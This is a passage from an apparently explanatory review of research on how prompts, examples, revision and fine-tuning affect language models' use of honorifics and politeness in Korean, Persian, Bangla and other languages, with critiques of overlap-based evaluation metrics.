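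The most common order of repair differs by language: explanation, apology and compensation in English; apology, explanation and compensation in Chinese; and empathy, apology and explanation in Korean. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, this pattern is evidence of what the model associates with each culture, though the researchers may be right that it reflects cultural differences. About 86 per cent of the Korean repairs include an explanation, which seems to conflict with the norm against making excuses to a superior, although an explanation is not always an excuse and the listener is not always a superior.

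### A second pass without an example

A model may improve a text just by rewriting it. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested this on literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, three of which involve Japanese or Chinese. Their simplest revision prompt was a request for a better version of the translation, with no example. Professional translators scored the results for four of the models. The table shows the change from the first draft, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

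| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |

All four models improved overall, mostly in how the text read, but accuracy (faithfulness to the original) fell slightly for three of them. NormGenesis similarly reports a large gain in language quality and a small one in norms. A plain second pass might therefore have produced a good part of the NormGenesis gain. The tasks are too different to say how much, and the NormGenesis norm scores had little room to rise.

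Tan and colleagues also looked at how models revise. DeepSeek-V3's confidence in a word in the first draft was no better than chance at predicting whether the model would change it, and the same was true of the other models. The models therefore don't seem to target the words they were least sure of, as one would expect if they found and fixed weak spots the way a human editor typically does. Tan and colleagues conclude that models mostly rewrite a text towards the style they prefer.

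Asking a model to revise a draft could make its honorifics worse. In Kim and Lee's Korean example, GPT-4o changed two haeyo sentences to hapsyo when it revised them. If a model tends to use one speech level, asking it to improve a correct draft could push the draft towards that level. An expert's example might help by giving the model a different style to follow, but the NormGenesis scores can't confirm this because there is no revision without an example to compare against.

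The wording of a revision prompt can also influence what the model changes. When Tan and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to concentrate on accuracy, an automatic measure of accuracy rose by 1.0 point, whereas it fell by 0.2 with the general prompt. Asking for a list of errors first was less useful, and with DeepSeek-V3 the translators' overall scores rose by 1.7 points instead of 7.8. Revising in small pieces also helped. GPT-4o changed about 1 per cent of the words when it revised a whole document at once and around 20 per cent when it went sentence by sentence.

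A developer who wants consistent Korean could combine these findings by naming the speech level and having the model revise one sentence at a time. Nobody appears to have tested this on honorifics.

### Instructions, examples and training in Persian etiquette

No published study appears to have compared instructions, examples and revision on the same model for honorifics or social norms. The closest study, *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), tests language models on *taarof*, Persian ritual politeness in which people offer, refuse and insist. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger should insist on paying.

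Each prompt described the place, the two people and the situation, and the model had to reply. GPT-4 judged whether the reply met an expectation based on published work about Persian etiquette. Its judgements matched people's on 94 per cent of the 50 replies checked. The five models, all from 2024, replied correctly in no more than 42 per cent of the scenarios that called for taarof, and in 76 to 93 per cent of scenarios where directness was more appropriate.

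The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3 8B, a small model, by giving it 12 examples in the prompt, one for each topic, and separately by fine-tuning it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, one good and one bad. Judging by the percentages, the test set had 78 scenarios that called for taarof and 27 that did not.

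| Method | Right when taarof was expected | Right when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples | 57.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the score by 20 points without any training. The model then got 45 scenarios right, only one fewer than with supervised fine-tuning, though Gohari Sadr and colleagues write that it still lagged behind fine-tuning. DPO was clearly better, with 62. Native Persian speakers averaged 81.8 per cent on a different selection of scenarios. The trained models also did better when taarof was out of place, so they hadn't just learned to refuse every offer. For the prompt with examples, only the score on taarof scenarios is available, so it may have made the model refuse too often.

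DPO's lead may come from training on bad replies paired with good ones. The NormGenesis revision prompt also pairs an original draft with the expert's correction. If this contrast is what helps, a few corrected mistakes in a prompt might help more than the same number of perfect replies. This is speculative, because DPO used many more pairs than a prompt could hold and changed the model's weights.

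The study has an important limit as a test of instructions, because its basic prompt mentioned Iran but didn't explain taarof. The model had to know the custom already. Gohari Sadr and colleagues doubt that explicit rules could capture taarof, since Persian speakers learn it through years of practice. They may be right about the finer points, but a sentence such as "decline an offer at first, and insist on paying" would cover many of their scenarios, and they didn't try one.

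They found that simply translating the prompts into Persian, with no rules or examples, raised GPT-4o's score on the taarof scenarios by 33 points, DeepSeek-V3's by 32 and Llama 3's by 13. In the value surveys, changing the language of the question had little effect. This may be because the surveys require a number as an answer, while a conversation in Persian leads the models to use the phrases that Persian speakers use in that situation. Sakai and colleagues saw a similar effect with Japanese emails.

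Taarof depends mainly on what a person says, such as whether they accept a cup of tea, and most of these tests were in English. A model could learn to refuse the tea and still choose the wrong verb ending in Korean. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023) is the only older comparison that directly concerns honorific grammar. It compared instructions with fine-tuning for putting Japanese sentences into the right honorific form. With instructions alone, GPT-3 scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on the parts of the test, but the model is so old that these scores reveal little about those in use today.

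Examples still help some newer models to judge politeness. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For rating politeness, prompts with examples were the best or joint best on seven of the eight. They cut Claude Haiku 4.5's error from 15.5 to 6.0 per cent. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was more accurate when the prompt gave it a persona. The models only rated existing text, so the study doesn't show whether examples would make their own writing more polite.

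Hong and colleagues said they would release their code and data, which would make the missing comparisons fairly easy to run. One group of drafts could come from a prompt that already contains the expert's corrected pair, and another from a prompt that names each speaker's speech level. GPT-4.1 or a newer model could then revise the original drafts with and without the example. Native speakers would have to rate all the versions without knowing which was which, and researchers could count the mixed apologies by checking verb endings.

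## Bangla: official letters by instruction and by training

The Persian study compared examples with fine-tuning but never gave the model written rules. *Polite on the Surface, Wrong in Practice* (Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues, May 2026) tested such rules on official letters in Bengali, which its speakers call Bangla. It compared a bare request, a prompt that spells out the letter's format, and fine-tuning, but did not test examples. Native speakers scored honorifics separately from layout. The results give a rough estimate of how much a better prompt can achieve: the detailed prompt closed about half of the gap between the bare request and the fine-tuned models on honorifics and about four fifths on layout, although it is unclear which models those figures describe.

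### One wrong pronoun

A student writing to a headmaster has to use the respectful *āpni*, not the familiar *tumi*. In the study's opening example, a model starts with a respectful "your school", then asks *tumi ki āmāke tin diner chuṭi dite pārbe?* ("can you give me three days' leave?") and closes respectfully. The question should have used *āpni* and the matching verb, *pārben*. Changing pronouns halfway through a letter looks rude or careless because the letter has one reader and one purpose, though two people who talk regularly may move from one pronoun to the other as they get closer.

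Shuvo and colleagues write that no native speaker would make this mistake. That seems too strong, because they discarded about 23 per cent of the Bengali website texts they considered for inconsistent registers or faulty structure. Models trained on such pages could reproduce the same faults.

Choosing the pronoun should be easy, because models already tend to use *āpni* when the prompt leaves the choice open. An official letter therefore mostly tests whether a model can use *āpni* throughout.

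### The letters in BLADE

The researchers built a dataset called BLADE, with 4,196 requests and example answers on 2,008 topics. The topics include 1,221 applications, such as a request for sick leave, and 787 dialogues. The texts came from nine government-approved school textbooks (1,972), educational websites (1,382) and the researchers (842). Two outside linguists reviewed the researchers' own texts.

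A formal application in BLADE needs seven parts in a fixed order: date, addressee, subject line, salutation, a body of at least two paragraphs, closing and signature. It must also use *āpni* and its verb forms throughout. A program searched the formal texts for *tumi*, *tui* and their possessives, and the researchers corrected or removed those that contained real errors.

BLADE is a better guide to letters than to conversation, because its rule for dialogues fits Bengali less well. Each dialogue has to keep one register throughout, but a pupil calls a teacher *āpni* and the teacher calls the pupil *tumi*. The Javanese conversation test handled this better by setting a level for each speaker.

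Shuvo and colleagues trained four small models on 3,356 of the pairs and kept 420 for testing. These were an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-8B below), Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 1.5B and TigerLLM 1B, which was built for Bengali. They prompted five other models without training them: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2 and Gemma 2 9B. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

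### How much the better prompt helped

Three experts in Bengali philology rated 100 texts on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The study calls its third measure "cultural alignment" but defines it as consistency of honorific register.

| Measure | Bare request | Prompt with format | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap closed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1.85 | 4.20 | 4.72 | 82% |
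| Fluency | 2.40 | 3.80 | above 4.6 | 54–64% |
| Register consistency | 2.15 | 3.50 | above 4.6 | 47–55% |

The last column divides the prompt's gain over the bare request by fine-tuning's gain over the same baseline. For register, the prompt added 1.35 points. Fine-tuned models scored between 4.6 and the maximum of 5, so fine-tuning added between 2.45 and 2.85 points.

Even the detailed prompt's score of 3.50 is poor for official letters, since a single *tumi* can spoil one. The study doesn't report how many letters contained an informal pronoun, though the program that searched the dataset for them could have checked the models' letters. It would have missed some errors, because Bengali speakers often drop the pronoun, and *pārbe* alone can mean either "you (informal) will be able to" or "he or she will be able to". But a count of letters with a wrong pronoun would be easier to interpret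 than an average rating.

It is also unclear which model wrote the letters the raters saw. Shuvo and colleagues list the first two sets of scores under their five prompted models without naming one, and elsewhere attribute the 1.85 to the strongest zero-shot model, which would be Gemini 2.5 Flash. That attribution is hard to believe, because the three scores for the bare request average 2.13, below the 2.21 that Llama 3.2 3B averaged before training. Llama's sample letter from that stage is gibberish full of temperatures, and raters would be unlikely to prefer it to a letter by Gemini 2.5 Flash, even one with a wrong pronoun.

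DeepSeek-8B's average before training was also 2.13. If the raters' baseline was DeepSeek-8B, the comparison would be better than it looks, because the same model would appear in all three columns. But the study reports no test of that model with the detailed prompt, so the match may be a coincidence. The sample was probably also small. Ten conditions have human scores, and if the 100 texts were split equally among them, each score is based on ten texts.

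### What the two prompts contained

The study describes its zero-shot prompt in three different ways. In the introduction, the prompt is a one-sentence request for a leave application to a school principal. In the sample outputs, it is only the letter's title. According to the methods section, the zero-shot models already received the structured template used for training. The study doesn't include the detailed prompt, which it calls "format-matched", and its appendix on prompts has only the one for the LLM judge.

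The training template is probably close to the detailed prompt. It sets the order as subject, salutation, body and closing, and asks for consistent honorifics. It then gives the addressee, the applicant, the reason for leave, the dates, a closing phrase and a limit of 150 to 200 words. If the zero-shot models had all this too, the improvement came from a further instruction that readers can't see.

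If this was the detailed prompt, it was much more specific about layout than about respect. It named four of the seven parts of a letter but neither pronoun, and a letter that used *tumi* throughout would have met its request for consistency. This could explain why structure improved more than register. A line such as "call the headmaster *āpni*, never *tumi*, and make the verbs agree" would be a stronger test of prompting. In the Tulu study, pairing each wrong word with its replacement cut errors substantially.

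### Scores for overlap with the reference

Shuvo and colleagues also compared the outputs with BLADE's own answers, using five automatic measures:

- BLEU, also used in the Javanese tests, counts shared words and short phrases.
- chrF counts shared runs of a few characters, on the same scale of 0 to 100.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, on a scale of 0 to 1.
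- Word error rate is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to get the reference, divided by the reference's length. Lower is better.
- BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, as represented by a language model. Higher is better.

All five prompted models improved on every measure with the detailed prompt. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them overall, with the fine-tuned models.

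| Model | BLEU | chrF | ROUGE-L | Word error rate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bare request | 7.9 | 41.0 | 0.25 | 1.93 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt with format | 9.1 | 45.7 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.751 |
| DeepSeek-8B, fine-tuned | 17.7 | 45.9 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 15.3 | 46.6 | 0.62 | 1.33 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, fine-tuned | 16.3 | 36.1 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.748 |
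| TigerLLM 1B, fine-tuned | 7.2 | 33.8 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.716 |

With the detailed prompt, Gemini had the highest BERTScore and came within a point of the best chrF score, but the best fine-tuned model scored almost twice as high on BLEU. Kimi K2 with the detailed prompt had the highest ROUGE-L score, 0.73. That score may be an error, because it is so inconsistent with the model's BLEU score of 5.1.

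The word error rates are odd too. A blank page would score 1, because every word of the reference would be missing, and only Qwen2 did better. Rates above 1 mean that the outputs were longer than the references. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3.9 with the bare request, so its answers must have averaged almost four times the length of the references. Chatbots often add explanations or alternative versions to a letter, and a prompt that discourages this can improve the score without making the letter more polite.

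Fine-tuning also has an advantage on these measures because the training and test texts come from the same textbooks and websites. Each topic has about two texts, and the researchers split them at random within each domain, so a test letter could easily closely resemble one in the training set.

The sample outputs suggest that the models nearly memorised some letters. Asked only for an "application for advance leave", the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 dated its letter 18 October 2024 and addressed it to Solmaid High School and College in Dhaka. Both details appear in a sick-leave letter that the study prints as an example from BLADE. The body of Llama's letter opens with a sentence identical to one attributed to the fine-tuned DeepSeek-8B. Llama also added a second, garbled appeal after the signature, which breaks the study's structural rules, yet the researchers gave the output 9.5 out of 10.

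Some copying is appropriate here because official Bengali letters have set phrases that a headmaster expects to see. But a prompt could also supply these phrases, as the longest prompt for the Japanese emails did, so the BLEU gap doesn't show that a model needs training to use them.

### Why overlap cannot measure respect

A letter can match the reference almost perfectly and still be insulting. Suppose a 150-word letter is identical to the reference except that it uses *tumi* and *pārbe* instead of *āpni* and *pārben*. BLEU combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference. Here those shares are 148 of 150, 145 of 149, 142 of 148 and 139 of 147, which gives a score of 96.6. No model in the study averaged more than 18. A polite letter about a different illness at a different school would score far lower than the rude one.

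*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) found the same weakness in translations of emotional text. BLEU penalised a mistake in the word that carried the feeling no more than a mistake in any other word. BERTScore did not adequately register when a word was changed to its opposite. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced that measure, reports that it recognises synonyms well. This is a drawback for honorifics, since *āpni* and *tumi* both mean "you".

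Shuvo and colleagues consider chrF the most faithful of their measures because it is sensitive to the verb endings that show respect. But these endings can differ by a single character, as in *karechen* and *kareche*, which Mukherjee and colleagues list as the honoured and plain forms of "has done". A few missing characters barely change the score of a long letter.

Research on rewriting text in a more formal style usually scores formality separately from meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) tested chrF as a measure of whether a rewrite kept its meaning, and chrF matched human rankings of pairs of systems in 37 of 40 comparisons across four languages. The study measured formality with models built for that purpose, and the better type matched human rankings in 35 of 40. In *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018), which studied rewrites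 of informal English, BLEU correlated almost not at all with people's overall ranking of the rewrites. A separate formality score correlated at about 0.56 with human ratings of formality.

Newer translation systems have the same problem. *Omnilingual MT* reports that automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgement but were poor at catching wrong registers. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, studied film dialogue translated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the translations that standard quality measures placed in the top quarter, 10 to 12 per cent met at most 60 per cent of a checklist covering meaning, tone and social fit. In one of these, the model used an informal Bengali pronoun for a vulnerable guest instead of a respectful one, and two of the measures found no errors.

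Gemini's high chrF and BERTScore in the BLADE study are therefore weak evidence that a prompt can match training on honorifics, and the fine-tuned models' lead on BLEU is equally weak evidence against it. The human ratings are the only direct evidence, and they favour fine-tuning. TigerLLM did worse than the prompted Gemini on four of the five automatic measures, yet people gave its texts 4.61 on average, compared with 3.83 for the unnamed model with the detailed prompt.

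### Cultural data or a larger model?

Shuvo and colleagues conclude that for languages like Bengali, culturally specific training data matter more than model size. Their main evidence is that the fine-tuned Qwen2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on BERTScore and word error rate when Gemini received only the bare request. With the detailed prompt, Gemini overtook Qwen2 on BERTScore but not on word error rate.

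The fine-tuned models are also different from the models given the detailed prompt, so the comparison changes both the method and the model. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have fine-tuned a larger model, such as Gemma 2 9B, or tested the small models with the detailed prompt before fine-tuning them.

The four fine-tuned models had the same training data, and the larger ones did better.

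| Model | Parameters | Human score (1–5), before and after training | GPT-4.1 score (1–10), before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 8 billion | 2.13 → 4.74 | 3.8 → 8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 2.21 → 4.70 | 4.2 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2.05 → 4.63 | 3.1 → 8.4 |
| TigerLLM 1B | 1 billion | 1.80 → 4.61 | 1.5 → 7.2 |

After training, the larger the model, the higher its score from both the human raters and the LLM judge, GPT-4.1. The human scores are too close together to support a firm conclusion, and the models differ in more than size. Still, TigerLLM came last even though it was the one built for Bengali. Sijan and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family were better at choosing Bengali forms of address. Gemma 3 scored 55 per cent with 12 billion parameters and 73 per cent with 27 billion.

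The study reports no GPT-4.1 scores for the prompted models, so the scores can't be used to compare training with prompting. The judge was also given BLADE's reference answer with each output, which could favour models trained on similar texts. It was asked whether the honorifics were consistent, so a letter written entirely with the familiar *tumi* could pass.

Average scores rose steadily as the researchers trained on larger shares of BLADE, with the biggest jump at half of the dataset. A template that named fields such as the subject line improved the fine-tuned models by a further 1.1 BLEU points on average, so a good prompt still helped after training. The study shows that a small model can learn to write this kind of letter from about 3,400 suitable examples, using only two modest graphics cards. That is useful for a school or a local office with little money, but it doesn't establish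 that data matter more than scale.

### The missing test with examples

A single textbook letter in the prompt would have supplied the order of the parts, the set phrases and the correct verb forms. Shuvo and colleagues didn't try this, so their comparison can't show whether closing the remaining gap requires training or only an example letter.

Examples have worked well in other Bengali tasks. In *When Less Is Enough* (2026), Gemini was given a detailed prompt with three examples and wrote news headlines that scored higher on every automatic measure than those from the best fine-tuned version of BanglaT5, a much smaller Bengali model. These measures are again based on overlap, but this time the prompted model did better.

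Examples can fix basic faults in small models' output, but they can also introduce new ones. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested seven models on Bengali dialects. Without examples, 91 per cent of the answers from Qwen3 4B were in an unusable format, and its translations had a BLEU score of 0.2; with examples, they reached 27.5. A Llama model converting dialect into standard Bengali used Roman letters in 70 per cent of cases without examples and in none with them. So a very low score before training, like those in the BLADE study, doesn't always mean that a model lacks ability in the language. But examples also led some models to replace correct answers with fluent sentences that resembled the examples and ignored the input, so a model given sample letters might write a headmaster a polite letter about the wrong student.

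### Longer prompts with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the letter test on 2026 models, but Haznitrama and Oh tested several of these models on translation, using increasingly detailed prompts. The table shows the average share of checklist requirements that models met when translating difficult film dialogue. The second column averages seven models, and the other two columns cover translation into Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean.

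| Prompt | Into Bengali, seven models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, four languages | Tiny Aya, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate literally | 46.9% | 40.3% | 25.9% |
| Same, with the conversation's context | 51.3% | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| Purpose, audience, register and other requirements | 58.8% | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| Same, with notes on the two languages and cultures | 59.8% | 75.2% | 30.2% |

The test's design partly explains the gains. The first two prompts told the model not to adapt tone or register, but the checklist required it to, so an ordinary request for a translation would probably have done better. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the checklists, using the same cultural notes, and judged the results.

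All seven models received the same prompts, but their gains differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 35 points from the fullest prompt, while Tiny Aya, the smallest model, gained 4. In Bengali, the cultural notes added only one point on average to a prompt that already covered purpose, audience and register.

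## Why instructions fall short: the explanations tested

Written rules about respect made no measurable difference to Javanese conversations, closed about half the gap in Bangla letters, and added little to Japanese emails once the prompt described the reader. The failures have at least five possible explanations, which call for different remedies, such as a word list, a firmer instruction or more training.

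| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The forms are missing from the training data | The model fails to recognise the forms as well as to write them, and a prompt helps only if it contains them |
| A common form crowds out a rare one | The model understands the rare form better than it writes it, and its errors lean towards the common form |
| The model can't get from a relationship to a form | The model writes the right form when the prompt names it, but not when the prompt only describes the people |
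| Small errors add up | Short texts are mostly fine, and long ones contain a few scattered slips |
| The model follows instructions less well outside English | Unrelated instructions, such as a word limit, fail about as often as instructions about respect |

Several of these could be true of the same model.

### Missing forms

Tulu fits this explanation best. Models that were only told to answer in Tulu used Kannada where they lacked Tulu, and adding Tulu words and verb tables to the prompt helped a great deal.

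Work on grammar suggests that other languages with very little text have the same problem. A prompt can do little when a model barely knows a language's grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six model families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 from 2026, on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, like "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Before the training that turns them into chatbots, the largest models averaged 98 per cent in the seven languages with the most web text and 65 per cent in the 36 with the least.

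However, those 36 languages include Gothic and Hittite, so they are a poor guide to Javanese. The test also covers only agreement in number, person and gender, which Korean and Japanese verbs don't mark.

GPT-4o seems to have understood polite Javanese better than it wrote it. In tests by Farhansyah and colleagues, it had a BLEU score of 33.3 when translating polite Krama into Indonesian, not far below its 38.3 for casual Ngoko. When translating from Indonesian, its score for Krama was only about half its score for Ngoko. Context may have helped it translate some Krama words into Indonesian, but if its training data had contained hardly any Krama, it should have struggled in that direction too.

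Korean is harder to reconcile with this explanation, since even the Korean companies' models did badly on haeyo.

An instruction that supplies no information can make a model perform worse. In the CultureManager study, Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 7B true-or-false questions about everyday culture in five countries. A role-play instruction lowered its F1 score for Turkey from 47.8 to 27.8 and also lowered its scores for China, Germany and Spain. Its score for South Korea rose from 38.3 to 40.0. The researchers argue that prompts depend on cultural knowledge the model already has, which would explain a lack of improvement but not the lower scores.

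### Crowding out

A model chooses each word from many candidates. Training gives each candidate a starting probability, and the prompt shifts these probabilities. One way to picture the shift is to treat the prompt as evidence and apply Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model gives a common speech level a probability of 0.70, a rare one 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.28 over other forms. The table shows how prompts of different strengths change the probabilities of the common and rare levels. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

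| Prompt | Strength in favour of the rare level | Rare : common | Rare level's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about level | 1 | 0.02 : 0.70 | 3% |
| Instruction | 10 | 0.20 : 0.70 | 22% |
| Exemplar | 100 | 2.00 : 0.70 | 74% |
| Whatever would give 95% | 665 | 13.30 : 0.70 | 95% |

The instruction has a large effect on this model, but the model would still choose the common level nearly four times out of five. If the rare level had started at 25 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the same instruction would have raised it to 78 per cent. This may be why a few lines about the reader were enough for GPT-4.5, which wrote fairly polite business Japanese by default.

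Real models may not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and examples don't always work better than instructions. In Tulu, a prompt with grammar rules did slightly better than one with 20 examples and no rules.

The strength of an instruction also depends on which forms the model takes it to distinguish. If a model takes "use haeyo" to mean "be polite", the instruction makes haeyo and hapsyo more likely by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. That would explain why Korean models confused the two polite levels but did well on casual hae. The Korean results are hard to explain by crowding-out alone, because assistants rarely use hae and models should therefore have done worst on it.

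The best evidence for crowding out comes from an early version of the Tulu prompt, which listed *yān* as the word for "I". The models kept writing the Kannada *naanu* anyway, so missing vocabulary can't explain that error. When Devadiga and Chopra added a list of the 15 most common mistakes, each with its replacement, contamination fell from 28 to 12 per cent.

Something similar happens with programming languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models drifted towards Python despite explicit instructions to use another language. The researchers attributed this to Python's large share of the training data. Choosing a programming language takes no social judgement, so models can apparently default to a common form even when there is no relationship to misread.

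Chatbot training may make this worse. When Chen and Jumelet compared Gemma 4 31B before and after that training, 14.5 per cent of the sentence pairs went from right to wrong and only 2.9 per cent from wrong to right. Losses were greater for rarer forms. The model lost 37 per cent of the pairs that tested the dual (a form for exactly two people or things) and 17 per cent of those in the second person, compared with 12 per cent in the third person. However, Gemma 4 had the most lopsided result of the six model families. Some of the loss could also come from the scoring, because the researchers tested the chatbot versions in a chat format, where a bare sentence is an unusual response.

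If a common form is the problem, banning it should help. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in 14 Indic languages on instructions that a program can check. The models were good at avoiding forbidden words and much worse at including required ones. Jayakumar and colleagues conclude that models can suppress a concept but have trouble producing an exact word. A simpler explanation is that most of the forbidden words would not have appeared anyway. With honorifics, the form to avoid is often the model's default, so a ban may fail more often than this test suggests, unless it also names a replacement, as the Tulu list did.

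### From a relationship to a form

A model told that a child is handing a grandmother her glasses has to work out who ranks higher, choose a speech level and find the words for it. LoCar named the level in the prompt, so the models only had to find the words, but they still failed about half of the haeyo replies. In the Javanese conversations, the guide matched levels to relationships, but the scores didn't change. Both results suggest that many models have trouble finding the words for a level, or at least that choosing the level isn't their only trouble.

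Some models can choose well from a description. The best ones picked an acceptable Bengali pronoun in about 85 per cent of scenarios. GPT-4.5 also switched to surnames in the Japanese emails once it knew who was writing to whom.

The Bengali test asked models which pronoun a speaker would use, but a model's answer may differ from what it would write. In Chen and Jumelet's study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the incorrect one in 79 per cent of cases, but chose correctly only 57 per cent of the time when asked directly. Gemma 4 31B did better when asked, scoring 82 per cent compared with 76 per cent when judged by probability. Direct questions can therefore understate or overstate how well a model uses the language.

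Braun's test of a small Japanese model offers some support for this explanation. The model's preferred wording usually changed when the honorific scenario changed, but it preferred the correct wording in only 55 per cent of items under one scenario and 34 per cent under the other. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model detected who was speaking to whom but often chose the wrong form.

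But as with the refusal items, these accuracy figures are inconsistent with the flip rate, whether the correct wording changes with the scenario in every item or in none.

### Errors that add up

In the earlier calculation for Korean replies, the chance of an error-free text falls as the text gets longer. If a model gets 97 per cent of its verb endings right and the errors are independent, the chance that a letter with 30 endings has no errors is 0.97 to the power 30, or about 40 per cent.

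But one slip can lead to the next, so the errors may be concentrated in fewer letters. If slips came in runs of three, a new run would start at only about one ending in a hundred, and about 74 per cent of letters would have no errors. If the model chose one level at the start and never changed it, 97 per cent of letters would be entirely right and 3 per cent entirely wrong. Average accuracy is the same in both cases as when slips are independent, so a user can't tell from it how many letters would need correcting.

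A model can make more than one mistake on each Korean verb. According to *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025), a verb can take up to seven suffixes in a fixed order, with the honorific *-si-* next to the stem.

Benchmarks of instruction following show a similar effect when a prompt contains several instructions. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) scored models on single instructions and on whole prompts, counting a prompt as failed if the model missed any instruction in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 86 per cent of the instructions but completed 74 per cent of the prompts. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 46 and 22 per cent. About half of the prompts contained only one instruction, so the difference must be larger for prompts with several. *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of translation with extra instructions, found that combining instructions reduces performance most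 when a model is already unreliable on one.

Accumulation explains the Bangla letter that uses *āpni*, slips into *tumi* for one question and returns to *āpni*. It can't explain the Javanese conversations, where each speaker had only one line. It also doesn't explain why the models in LoCar did so much better on hae than on haeyo when replying to the same kinds of question. Whole-reply scoring widens that difference, but something else must cause it.

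### Instructions outside English

Marco-Bench-MIF extends a popular English test of instruction following to 30 languages. Its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs or a particular word. Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy is 25 to 35 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

For the best models, the paper's own results show a much smaller gap in most languages. Its text says that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores only 50 to 60 per cent in languages such as Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh, but its table gives 62 per cent in Yoruba, 80 in Nepali and 76 in Kazakh, compared with 90 in English. GPT-4o scored 88 in English and between 79 and 80 in Korean, Japanese, Bengali and Nepali. It scored only 73 in Polish, although far more text exists in Polish than in Nepali. Weaker models do show a large gap, with Llama 3.1 8B falling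 from 71 per cent in English to 24 in Korean.

Some of the gap comes from how the tests were translated. When Zeng and colleagues replaced machine-translated prompts with carefully localised ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in Yoruba rose by about 7 points. In most languages they localised only part of the material, so bad translations may still lower some scores.

Jayakumar and colleagues' newer results show how much this depends on the model. The table gives the percentage of prompts completed, out of 321 with the same content in every language.

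| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Nepali | Average of 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 38.2 |

A loss of five or six points can't explain most failures with honorifics in large models. It may explain a good part of them in small models, and the Javanese, Persian and dialogue translation studies all include Llama 3.1 8B or a closely related model. GPT-4o's results on KITE also suggest a problem specific to the language, because the model did much worse on instructions about Korean than on general instructions in Korean.

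However, these benchmarks test both whether a model understands an instruction in another language and whether it can write the answer in that language. *IFMTBench* separates the two by keeping the translation task the same and giving the instructions in seven languages. Scores for a model's best and worst instruction languages differed by about 0.05 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1, and by less in larger models. Developers who write their instructions in English, as Tenzer and colleagues did for their Japanese emails, avoid this loss.

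### Which language reaches local knowledge

Writing the prompt in English may itself make the results worse if the model links local customs to the local language. In June 2026, Zhang, Fei and colleagues tested this in *The Masked Advantage* with about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 13 languages, including Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Bengali and Nepali. They asked multiple-choice questions in English and in the local language. Only some of the questions needed local knowledge, such as history or customs.

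They converted the scores to a log-odds scale that adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, then calculated

knowledge gap = (local − English on local questions) − (local − English on general questions)

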